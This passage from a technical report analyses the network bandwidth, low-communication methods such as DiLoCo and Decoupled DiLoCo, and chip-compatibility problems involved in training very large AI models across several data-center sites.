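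The reason is that extra experts enlarge the gradient but not the activations. If the pipeline crosses the link at only one point in the model, the two methods send equal amounts when the number of tokens in the batch equals the parameter count divided by the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers). With figures from Chen and colleagues, that works out to 25 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3. The pipeline sends less when the batch is smaller. For the Llama example's batch of 10 million tokens, the activations would come to 328 GB in each direction, compared with 810 GB for the gradient.

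Real pipelines often cross the link at more than one point. Meta's usual schedule cuts the model into small pieces and assigns them to the stages in turn, which reduces idle time inside a building. When the stages are in different buildings, it sends activations back and forth over the long link for every micro-batch, hundreds of times per step in Meta's largest jobs. When Li and colleagues halved the dense model's batch from 176 sequences to 88, data parallelism was no longer faster than pipeline parallelism, and with still smaller batches it was slower.

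This explains most of an apparent conflict between Meta's results and those of Chen and colleagues, who recommend pipelines between sites even for dense models. They simulated training Llama 3.1 405B across two sites, using schedules they had designed for slow links. At 4 GB/s, where sending the gradient alone would take more than three minutes, pipeline parallelism was three times as fast as data parallelism. The gap narrowed as bandwidth increased and was negligible above 1,024 GB/s, or about 8 Tbps. At 64 GB/s, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training on a single site. Delays between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage needed about 109 milliseconds for the forward pass of one micro-batch and could work on other micro-batches while it waited.

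Pipeline parallelism is therefore a useful alternative when the link is slow and the model has many experts. On the fast links that Epoch proposes, data parallelism is simpler, and no site has to wait for another in the middle of a step. Meta's poor result for data parallelism with 128 experts came from a run with little computation per step, since its batch had only about half a million tokens. At 1:16, the four remaining links carried roughly 200 GB/s, so sending a gradient for 40 billion parameters would have taken at least 0.4 seconds. Epoch's sites would exchange a gradient in half that time and compute for 4.8 seconds between exchanges.

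### Many small exchanges

The formula for exchange time also shows why software should send data over a long link in a few large messages rather than many small ones. If it waits for each message to arrive before sending the next, its transfer rate can't exceed the message size divided by the delay. Over 500 km, with a delay of 2.5 milliseconds, that limit is 3.2 GB/s for 8 MB messages and 800 GB/s for 2 GB messages, however fast the link is.

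Meta's measurements with these message sizes fit the pattern. Larger messages used much more of the available bandwidth, and the time per exchange generally rose linearly with distance. Direct transfers between two GPUs were faster than an all-reduce among 16, which requires more coordination. Beyond 100 km, the 2 GB all-reduce performed well only after engineers tuned its buffers by hand.

Ordinary training software breaks the gradient into many parts. Meta's fully sharded data parallelism works layer by layer, which led to 62 exchanges per step in a setup simulated by Li and colleagues, each among 1,024 GPUs in a ring. Every GPU passed on only a small piece of data at a time, so delay made up most of the transfer time, and raising it to 1 millisecond made steps much longer. If each of the 62 exchanges incurred the 24-millisecond delay of Epoch's ring, with no overlap, the delay alone would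 add 1.5 seconds to every step.

A hierarchical all-reduce avoids much of this, because only each building's gradient total crosses the long link. Each building has a complete set of parameters, so those never have to cross it. Li and colleagues tested this method on the dense model and found it 7 percent faster than full sharding at 1:16. At moderate oversubscription it was slightly slower, because the complete copies took up memory and left room only for smaller micro-batches. They expect this drawback to disappear in very large runs, which have to use micro-batches of a single sequence anyway. Nvidia used a similar arrangement in its test between Chicago and Virginia.

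### Lost packets

Networks send data in small packets, which can be lost when a switch's queue is full or noise corrupts them. Meta loses more than 20 times as many packets between regions as inside a building. Its networks recover with Go-Back-N, in which the sender resends the missing packet and everything after it. The sender detects the loss only after a round trip. At 50 GB/s and a delay of 1 millisecond each way, it has by then sent another 100 MB that it must resend.

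Packet loss and delay slow training much more together than separately. In Meta's simulation of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond with no packet loss made each step 7 percent longer with data parallelism and 10 percent longer with pipeline parallelism. When the network also lost 0.02 percent of packets, the same increase in delay made steps 30 percent longer with data parallelism and 93 percent longer with pipeline parallelism. Pipeline parallelism slows down more because each late message can leave the next stage idle.

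Epoch assumed an almost perfect network, with at most one wrong bit in 10<sup>15</sup>. That means about one repeated packet per exchange, which adds roughly a millisecond. It also assumed that the sender would repeat only the missing packet. At 4 KB per packet, the gradient fills about 35 billion packets, and the loss rate in Meta's simulation would lose 7 million of them on each link. A private network with no other traffic need not lose packets at that rate, but Epoch's bit-error figure covers only transmission errors, not packets that switches drop. Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data over long distances, so that the receiver can reconstruct missing packets without waiting for a repeat.

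Standard network cards can also limit bandwidth. Spreading a connection's packets over many paths can avoid congestion, but the packets then arrive out of order and the card has to track them. An Nvidia card that Li and colleagues examined can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 MB. With a delay of 1 millisecond, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second. Epoch's neighbouring sites have this delay because they are about 200 km apart on average, so filling a 6 Pbps link would take 375,000 connections. That is only two or three per GPU at an average site, so engineers could work around the limit if they planned for it.

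### What Epoch's conclusion depends on

Epoch's arithmetic is correct, and its conclusion would hold even if the network cost several times as much. Overlapping some communication with computation would make up for slower links. Propagation delay is also less of a problem than the length of the ring suggests. Meta's simulations with 1 millisecond of delay cover one hop between neighbouring sites, and the 7 percent slowdown came from software designed for a single building. However, Meta has not simulated a chain of 23 such hops, in which a slow link or a lost packet anywhere can delay the sum for every site.

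The exchange stays near 5 percent of the step only if batches of about a billion tokens work, the software sends the gradient as one continuous stream at nearly the full speed of the link, and the network loses almost no data. The first condition depends on how the model learns, so network equipment can't solve it. The other two are engineering problems with known remedies, though the largest public test of those remedies over a comparable distance, by Nvidia, used only 3,072 GPUs. Epoch also assumed that each site could coordinate its own 100,000 or more GPUs efficiently.

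A pool of existing campuses would need far less bandwidth than Epoch's ring, because today's models are smaller. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has a gradient of 5.6 TB. A link between two campuses 2,000 km apart would need about 190 Tbps in each direction, assuming five-second steps and the same 5 percent limit. Four pairs of fibres could carry that with the equipment Epoch priced.

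## Can the sites exchange less data and still train a good model?

Low-communication training avoids most of the traffic that lockstep training requires between sites. Each learner, a group of chips with its own copy of the model, trains separately for many steps at a time before the learners combine their copies. A learner can be a whole campus, part of one, or a single server. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may be worse than one trained in lockstep.

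### Local SGD and DiLoCo

Local SGD is the simplest method of this kind. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the most basic optimizer, and it moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. In local SGD, all learners start from the same parameters, take *H* steps on their own data, average their parameters, and start again from the average. If *H* is 1, this is equivalent to ordinary data parallelism, because averaging parameters after one step has the same effect as averaging gradients. With a larger *H*, the learners compute most of their gradients from parameters that no other learner has. The idea goes back to at least 1993 and has been reinvented under several names, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025).

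Google DeepMind researchers adapted it to language models in 2023 as DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. DiLoCo uses two optimizers. Each learner trains for *H* steps with an inner optimizer, usually AdamW. It then subtracts its new parameters from those it started with, and the difference is its outer gradient. The learners average their outer gradients in an all-reduce, and an outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. If *M* learners start from shared parameters θ and end at θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>M</sub>, the average outer gradient is

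*Δ = [(θ − θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + (θ − θ<sub>M</sub>)] ÷ M*

The outer optimizer is normally SGD with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. It keeps a running total *v*, which starts at zero, and makes two updates per round:

*v ← 0.9v + Δ*

*θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)*

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Suppose two learners start with a parameter at 10.0. After 30 steps, one has moved it to 9.4 and the other to 9.8, so their outer gradients are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. Local SGD would set the parameter to 9.6. With η at 0.5, DiLoCo moves it by 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.38, to 9.62. In the next round, the learners reach 9.22 and 9.42, for an average outer gradient of 0.3. The running total is now 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.66, and the parameter moves by 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.66), or about 0.45, to 9.17. It moves further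 than in the first round, even though the learners moved less, because they moved it in the same direction both times. The DiLoCo researchers found that this momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

An outer gradient contains one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, so DiLoCo saves bandwidth only by sending it less often. In the example of Llama 3.1 405B with 3.3-second steps, exchanging every 30 steps leaves 99 seconds of computation between exchanges. Keeping the exchange under 5 percent of that time requires 1.3 Tbps of bandwidth instead of 40 Tbps.

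On a slow enough link, the chips still spend most of their time waiting. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this for *GeoMesh*, their variant of DiLoCo, with four different Nvidia GPUs and links limited to between 580 and 940 megabits per second. They trained a model of only 150 million parameters and exchanged data every 50 steps. With ordinary DiLoCo, the GPUs spent 65.8 percent of the time on the exchange, and the fastest GPU spent another 20.9 percent waiting for the slower ones to finish their steps.

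### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo leaves the link idle for most of a round and then sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them in turn. With 24 fragments and an *H* of 24, the learners exchange a different fragment after each step and return to the first after step 25. Each fragment still crosses the link once every 24 steps, so the total amount of data is the same, but the most sent at once falls to about a twenty-fourth. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means roughly 34 GB instead of 810 GB.

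The learners also keep training while a fragment is being sent. They apply the combined update a few steps late, which hardly affects model quality if the delay is short. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of more than 100 papers, estimates that sending fragments, overlapping communication with training, and rounding each number to 4 bits together reduce the load on the link by a factor of about 100 compared with plain data parallelism.

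With 24 fragments, five-second steps and 16 bits per number, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 370 Gbps in each direction. Lockstep training would need 190 Tbps without overlap and about 9 Tbps even with perfect overlap. WhiteFiber already offers far more than 370 Gbps between two sites.

Streaming DiLoCo still makes the learners keep pace with each other, however. If one of them stops, the others can't complete the next exchange.

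### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google removed that restriction in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) replaces the all-reduce between learners with a central synchronizer, a program that holds the shared model and the state of the outer optimizer. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips because it only has to combine parameters.

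Each learner trains on its own data without waiting for the synchronizer or other learners. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a new version of a fragment arrives from the synchronizer, the learner overwrites its own version.

When a fragment is due, the synchronizer goes through four operations:

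1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This is the grace window.
3. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and combines their outer gradients, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data.
4. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all learners.

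The length of the grace window depends on how late an update may arrive. Google allowed a delay of two training steps, which is ten seconds if each step takes five. If the synchronizer needs two seconds to reach the quorum and four to exchange the fragment, it has four left and can use most of them to wait for slower learners. In a test with two generations of TPU, switching the window off lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.0 to 25.7.

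A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps counts twice as much as one that processed 12 million in 12 steps. A learner that processed 12 million in six steps counts as much as the first, because its larger batches gave it more accurate gradients.

The synchronizer also has to correct for averaging, which shortens the update to the shared model. Douillard and colleagues found that the outer gradients of different learners are almost perpendicular. The average of *M* perpendicular gradients of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √*M*, so with 16 learners the shared model would move only a quarter as far as one learner's gradient would move it. Google therefore averages the lengths and the directions separately for most of the model. In a test with 16 learners and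 a model of 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text and from 28.2 to 33.6 on images.

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), reports that its method needs 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth across eight data centers, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, and give the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95 percent of the time. Part of the saving comes from compression, because the lower figure assumes 4 bits per number. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps, still only one-sixtieth of what data parallelism needs. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

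Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States, with links of 2 to 5 Gbps between regions. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because each exchange fitted within a single training step. According to Douillard, it was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links.

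That comparison is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would fare with lockstep training. Douillard and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived" because they had not tried to get more bandwidth, which a large project would arrange in advance. Google reported the run's speed but not the number of tokens or the quality of the resulting model. The run shows that the system works over long distances and ordinary links, but evidence on quality has to come from elsewhere.

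### How much quality is lost?

In the announcement, Decoupled DiLoCo has an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for data parallelism. The technical paper has similar results for a 5-billion-parameter model that Google trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners. Without hardware failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, while data parallelism scored 70.1 and 58.7. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters scored half a point lower on text and 0.2 points higher on images with Decoupled DiLoCo than with data parallelism.

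Such differences are too small to tell apart from chance. After further training of the 5-billion-parameter models, the Decoupled DiLoCo version scored 18.6 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and the data-parallel version scored 21.4. On a mathematics test, the Decoupled DiLoCo version scored 35.4 and the data-parallel version 23.8. Benchmarks that vary this much are too imprecise to measure a small loss of quality, though they can rule out a large one.

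The loss on unseen text is a more sensitive measure. Charles and colleagues used it to compare DiLoCo with data parallelism at nine model sizes, using about 20 training tokens per parameter and having DiLoCo exchange data every 30 steps. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best settings for each method and number of learners. They predicted the best settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters and trained those models to check the predictions. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss differed from data parallelism's, with a plus sign where DiLoCo was worse.

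| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

(For four learners at 4 billion parameters, the paper prints +0.18 percent, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give +0.27.)

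Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so making up even these small differences takes a much larger percentage increase in compute. By the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to data parallelism, making up the 1.1 percent for eight learners would take about 25 percent more compute, and the 0.3 percent for four learners about 6 percent more.

Even this understates how much separating the learners hurts training. DiLoCo with one learner beats data parallelism at every size, although it saves no communication, because the outer optimizer's momentum improves training on its own. Sites training in lockstep could use the same optimizer and get the same benefit, so the fairer comparison is with one learner. Four learners need about 10 percent more compute than one at 10 billion parameters, and eight need about 35 percent more at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI estimated from the same study that going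 from one learner to eight hurts the model as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

Asynchronous updates can make the model even worse. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, an earlier asynchronous method called HALoS ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 25.7, against 23.0 for DiLoCo after the same number of tokens. HALoS applies each update as it arrives, even if a slow GPU computed it from an outdated version of the model. Google's synchronizer collects updates from several learners where it can, which may be why its models didn't get worse in the same way. But the HALoS result comes from a model with 150 million parameters, and HALoS and Google's method have not been compared directly.

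### Runs over the internet

The largest low-communication runs come from groups that pool computers over the internet, since they have no fast links between participants. The biggest, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), trained a dense model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run. Each participant acted as one learner, and up to 20 contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9.

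Covenant combined DiLoCo with much stronger compression. After 30 steps, each learner divided its outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each number's rounded value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed at full 32-bit precision. Each learner stored what it had not sent and added most of it to its next outer gradient, which is called error feedback. This probably explains why 2-bit numbers worked for Covenant but not for Google, which simply rounded every value.

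Lidin and colleagues report that the learners computed for 20 minutes per round and then took 70 seconds to exchange and apply their updates, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. Downloads were limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110. Those limits probably apply to each GPU rather than each participant, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. Even eight times that bandwidth is very little for a data center.

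The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model. Both of those were trained on conventional clusters with more tokens. The finished model did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 percent against 84.3 and 82.9. But the three models had different training data and recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data could easily hide a loss of quality from DiLoCo. Covenant shows that about 17 learners can train a model of this size to a respectable standard, but measuring the penalty would require a lockstep run on the same data.

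Agora, the 40-day run on consumer GPUs, did not use DiLoCo. Few participants could hold a whole copy of its 8.6-billion-parameter model, so Avraham and colleagues divided it into a pipeline of seven stages and assigned several machines to each. They restricted the activations to a small set of directions, which reduced traffic between stages by a factor of about 100. Machines working on the same stage trained separately and periodically averaged a small random selection of their parameters, such as 5 percent, in the background. Late averages did little harm because parameters change slowly from step to step.

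The resulting loss was within "a small margin" of a centralised reference run. In smaller tests with a model of about a billion parameters, training suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging. This result is encouraging for pools with unreliable members, but large campuses would not need to split a model between them.

### The gap to frontier runs

We can compare these runs with frontier training by using the usual estimate of training compute, six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. The figure for Agora is its developers' own measurement. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in an earlier run, using DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps.

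| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Learners | Training FLOP | Quality compared with lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo scaling study | 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 8 | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Loss 1.1% higher |
| DiLoCo scaling study | 10 billion | 200 billion | 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Loss 0.3% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 | 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Text +0.2 points, images −0.9 |
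| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Text −0.3 points, images +0.1 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, four regions | 12 billion | Undisclosed | 8 | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Agora | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Several per stage | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Loss slightly higher |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | No matched run |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No matched run |

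Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario implies about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 4, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra. If its pretraining took 100 days on 100,000 B200s at 40 percent of their peak speed, it used about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as Covenant. That estimate is about 26,000 times as much as the 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP used in the largest experiment that compared low-communication and lockstep training under the same conditions.

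The internet runs are small mainly because their organisers have few chips. Covenant averaged 17 participants with eight GPUs each, or about 135 GPUs in total. Epoch AI concluded that internet training is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to assemble enough compute this decade, even though their largest runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020. A pool of America's leading firms would have plenty of chips, but there is no evidence that the method works as well on a frontier model as on a small one.

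### Larger models or more learners

The penalty will probably shrink as models grow. In the scaling study, it fell steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters for every number of learners above one. If the fitted curves hold for larger models, four learners will match data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and eight at about 10 billion. More training data also seems to help. Google's 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with Decoupled DiLoCo after 26 billion tokens, but after 1.3 trillion it scored 0.4 points higher on text and 1.5 higher on images. Both trends favour frontier developers, who train very large models on very large datasets.

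The results at 4 and 10 billion parameters are less encouraging. With four learners, the penalty stayed at 0.3 percent from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, although the curves predicted that DiLoCo would be 0.4 percent better than data parallelism at 10 billion. At that size, the curves underestimated the loss of both methods by 3 to 4 percent, about ten times the difference between the methods. Charles and colleagues regard their predictions as accurate because the measured losses were within a few percent of the curves, but errors that large leave it uncertain whether the penalty disappears in a model a hundred times larger. The researchers also didn't tune the settings of the two largest models directly, and better settings might have reduced the penalty.

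More learners make the penalty larger at every model size in the study. Each learner sees a smaller part of the data, and the learners' outer gradients have less in common than gradients from a single shared model. In Google's tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 8 to 16 learners left the text score unchanged but lowered the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. Google expects larger models and more data to offset this. Epoch AI extended the trend much further and estimated that 10,000 learners would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run, if every eightfold increase in learners multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. No experiment has come near that number of learners, so the estimate is rough.

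Each campus could train in lockstep internally and act as a single learner, so a pool of rival firms' largest campuses might have between four and twenty learners, not thousands. The experiments with four and eight learners are therefore the relevant ones, even though their models were far too small.

With so few learners, batch size becomes a problem again. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of learners. Eight learners would share a batch about twice the size of a single learner's, so each would get only a quarter as many tokens per step. A campus with 100,000 chips would have to divide that smaller batch among all of them. DiLoCo tolerates oversized batches better than data parallelism does, so the firms could use larger ones and accept some loss of quality. But low-communication training raises the limit on batch size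 much less than it lowers the need for bandwidth.

For firms that can afford fibre, the saving in bandwidth may not be worth the extra compute. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario, the network costs less than 2 percent as much as the buildings and chips. If low-communication training needs even 6 percent more compute, as it did with four learners at 10 billion parameters, a faster link is cheaper. Meta insists on methods that leave the mathematics unchanged, which is consistent with this. Low-communication training makes more sense where fast links don't exist yet, where sites are free only part of the time, or where failures and slow chips would hold up a lockstep run.

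## What makes Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips hard to combine?

Nearly all training runs across several sites have used a single type of chip, but America's leading firms would bring at least three types to a shared run. These chips all spend most of a training step multiplying matrices, and a gradient is a list of numbers whichever chip computes it, so the mathematics doesn't prevent them from training one model together. They are hard to combine because they run at different speeds, need different software and don't produce exactly the same numbers.

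### The current chips

| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers | 35 PFLOPS | 12.6 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 17.5 PFLOPS | Not listed | 2.5 PFLOPS |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 4 PFLOPS | Not listed | 0.67 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 155 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 3.6 TB/s | About 2.4 TB/s | 2.2–2.6 TB/s |
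| Chips on the fastest network | 72 | 9,600 | 144 |
| Shape of that network | Switched | 3D torus | Switched |

(One PFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.)

The Rubin speeds are NVIDIA's figures for a data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, divided by 40,000. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reprints NVIDIA's memory and link figures. Google's comparison table, in Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer*, gives the chip's speed only at 4-bit precision and omits its link bandwidth. NAND Research, an analyst firm, lists 19.2 terabits per second for a sister chip and says both chips' links are twice as fast as the previous generation's. The Trainium3 speeds come from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, whose documentation gives two different figures for the link.

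Matching one Rubin's peak speed takes six Trainium3 chips at 16 bits, seven at 8 bits and 14 at 4 bits. The number doubles between 8 and 4 bits because Trainium3, unlike Rubin, is no faster at 4 bits. Whole systems are more closely matched than single chips, because Amazon's UltraServer has 144 chips and a Rubin rack has 72. The rack has three times the UltraServer's 16-bit speed and about the same amount of memory.

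These ratios will change. Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). That would make it roughly as fast as Rubin. Any real pool would also contain several older generations of chips from each company.

### Programming and compilers

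Each type of chip has its own instructions, so programmers or compilers have to translate the model into them. On Nvidia GPUs, programmers write the most demanding operations as small programs called kernels in Nvidia's CUDA language, or take them from Nvidia's libraries. Google's TPUs rely on XLA, a compiler that takes in the whole training step and decides how to arrange it on the chips. Amazon's equivalent for Trainium is Neuron. Programmers can also write kernels by hand for both chips, using Pallas for TPUs and NKI for Trainium.

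A model written in a general framework such as JAX or PyTorch can in principle be compiled for any of these chips. Keeping it fast on a different chip is harder, because fast kernels depend on hardware details. For example, Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's GPUs use groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave part of an AMD chip idle.

Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) details what it takes to overcome such differences. It describes how Meta and AMD moved the training of recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements for users, from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. This should be an easy case in some ways, because the two GPUs have almost the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, and AMD provides a tool that translates CUDA code automatically.

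The translated code worked but was slow. Operations in which many threads update the same number could take more than ten times as long as on a B200, because the MI350X consists of eight smaller chips that have to coordinate each update. The engineers rewrote kernels, improved AMD's libraries for matrix multiplication and communication, and changed the models' settings to use the AMD chip's larger memory. Training then ran up to 1.5 times as fast as with the directly translated code.

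On ten production models, AMD's MI350X averaged 101 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch size. Individual models ranged from 82 to 130 percent. The comparison somewhat favours AMD, because Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts but limits its B200s to 750, below their usual 1,000.

The paper gives no figure for engineering time, but it has 58 authors. AI agents are now doing part of this work. Meta gave its agents dozens of kernels, and they optimized more than 80 percent of them and cut development time to about a tenth. One kernel had taken twice as long to run on the MI350X as on the B200. After an agent rewrote it, it ran 15 to 20 percent faster on the MI350X than on the B200.

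Meta's results are only partial evidence about large language models. The ten models trained on 8 to 128 GPUs each. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not published their speed. Language models have a more uniform structure, which should make porting easier, but compiler-generated kernels for a small language model were 30 percent slower on the MI350X. TPUs and Trainium differ from Nvidia's GPUs more than AMD's do. Zhang and colleagues expect their agents' methods to extend to both but have reported results only for GPUs and Meta's own chips.

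### The same program on each chip in turn

*AXLearn* (Zhou, 2026) describes an Apple training system that runs the same JAX program on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium2, the predecessor of Trainium3. Engineers write a model once instead of porting it to each type of chip. The system has a set of rules for each type, which determine how to divide the model, which kernels to use and which intermediate results to keep in memory. Apple has trained thousands of models with it over several years.

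In each test run, Apple trained on only one type of chip, not on all three at once. The results below are for Llama 2 70B, with the same batch size on each type.

| Chips | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip | Model FLOP utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 Nvidia H100 | 456,000 | 890 | 40.0% |
| 512 Google TPU v5p | 360,000 | 700 | 68.0% |
| 1,024 Amazon Trainium2 | 374,000 | 365 | 25.0% |

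Peak speed is a poor guide for dividing work between sites. The figures imply that a Trainium2 has about 1.4 times the peak speed of a TPU v5p, yet it processed only about half as many tokens. Zhou had no other system on Trainium2 to compare with, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the chip and how much from immature software.

Using one program for every chip can also reduce speed somewhat. On the same H100s, Apple's system was 15 percent slower than Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training library, which processed 538,000 tokens per second, according to Apple's *AXLearn* paper (2026). On TPUs, AXLearn was slightly faster than MaxText, which supports only GPUs and TPUs.

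Marin, an open project for developing language models, has both TPUs and GPUs but uses them separately. Its users submit every job to one scheduler, which can run it on TPUs in Google's cloud or pass it to H100 GPUs at CoreWeave, a cloud company. Marin's *Training on Cloud GPUs* explains that the scheduler can pass on only whole jobs, so a single experiment "targets GPUs or TPUs, not both". The two clouds also don't share storage, and the GPU machines have no credentials for Google's cloud, so a GPU run has to convert a dataset into tokens even if a TPU run has already done so. These problems are separate from any differences in the chips' arithmetic, and rival firms would face them across many more clusters.

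Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic is the best-known user of all three chip families. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, excerpted by InfoQ (2025), the company wrote that it serves its Claude models to users on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) lists Anthropic among the customers that have cut their training and inference costs with Trainium. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 had most of its training and inference infrastructure on TPUs and Trainium.

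None of these statements mentions a single training run that used two chip families at once. Anthropic could have used different chips to train different models, or for different stages of one model's development. It has evidently learned to run its software on all three families, which is much of the work a mixed run would require.

### Communication libraries

Chips can add their numbers together in an all-reduce only if they use the same plan for which chip sends to which, how large each piece of data is, and how the receiver detects that a piece has arrived in full. Each company's communication library sets these details for its own hardware. Nvidia's library is NCCL and AMD's is RCCL, and a GPU running one cannot join an all-reduce run by the other. Google's TPUs use communication code that XLA builds into the program, and Amazon's Trainium chips use Neuron's communication code.

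Even a difference in the size of memory lines can slow communication. One of the fast protocols that Meta started with writes data in 128-byte units. AMD's GPUs handle memory in 64-byte lines, so each write was split in two. Meta switched to 64-byte units, each with 56 bytes of data and 8 bytes of flags that mark the data as complete. This doubled the speed of the two operations that fully sharded data parallelism depends on. Together with other changes, it brought AMD's RCCL from half the speed of Nvidia's NCCL to within 10 to 15 percent of it.

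If two types of chip have no library in common, each can copy its data to its server's main memory, and CPUs can send it over an ordinary network. This is much slower than the chips' own links. By AWS's figures, an UltraServer has 28,800 gigabits per second for outside traffic, or 25 GB/s for each Trainium3, which is less than a fortieth of the chip's link bandwidth inside the UltraServer.

This rules out tensor parallelism between chips from different companies. Exchanging gradients once per step is much easier, and several groups have written libraries that let different vendors' chips do this. The hardware may also become more compatible. Amazon and Nvidia are preparing Trainium4 systems that use NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's fast links for other companies' chips. But Trainium4 and Nvidia's Rubin chips would still need a common library to run an all-reduce together.

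### Network shape and memory

Nvidia's racks and Amazon's UltraServers connect their chips through switches, so any chip can send data to any other without going through a third. Google arranges its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to six neighbours and the links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. In a block of 512 TPUs, eight along each side, a message to a randomly chosen chip crosses six links on average. If all the chips send data to randomly chosen others at once, each gets only about a sixth of its total link bandwidth.

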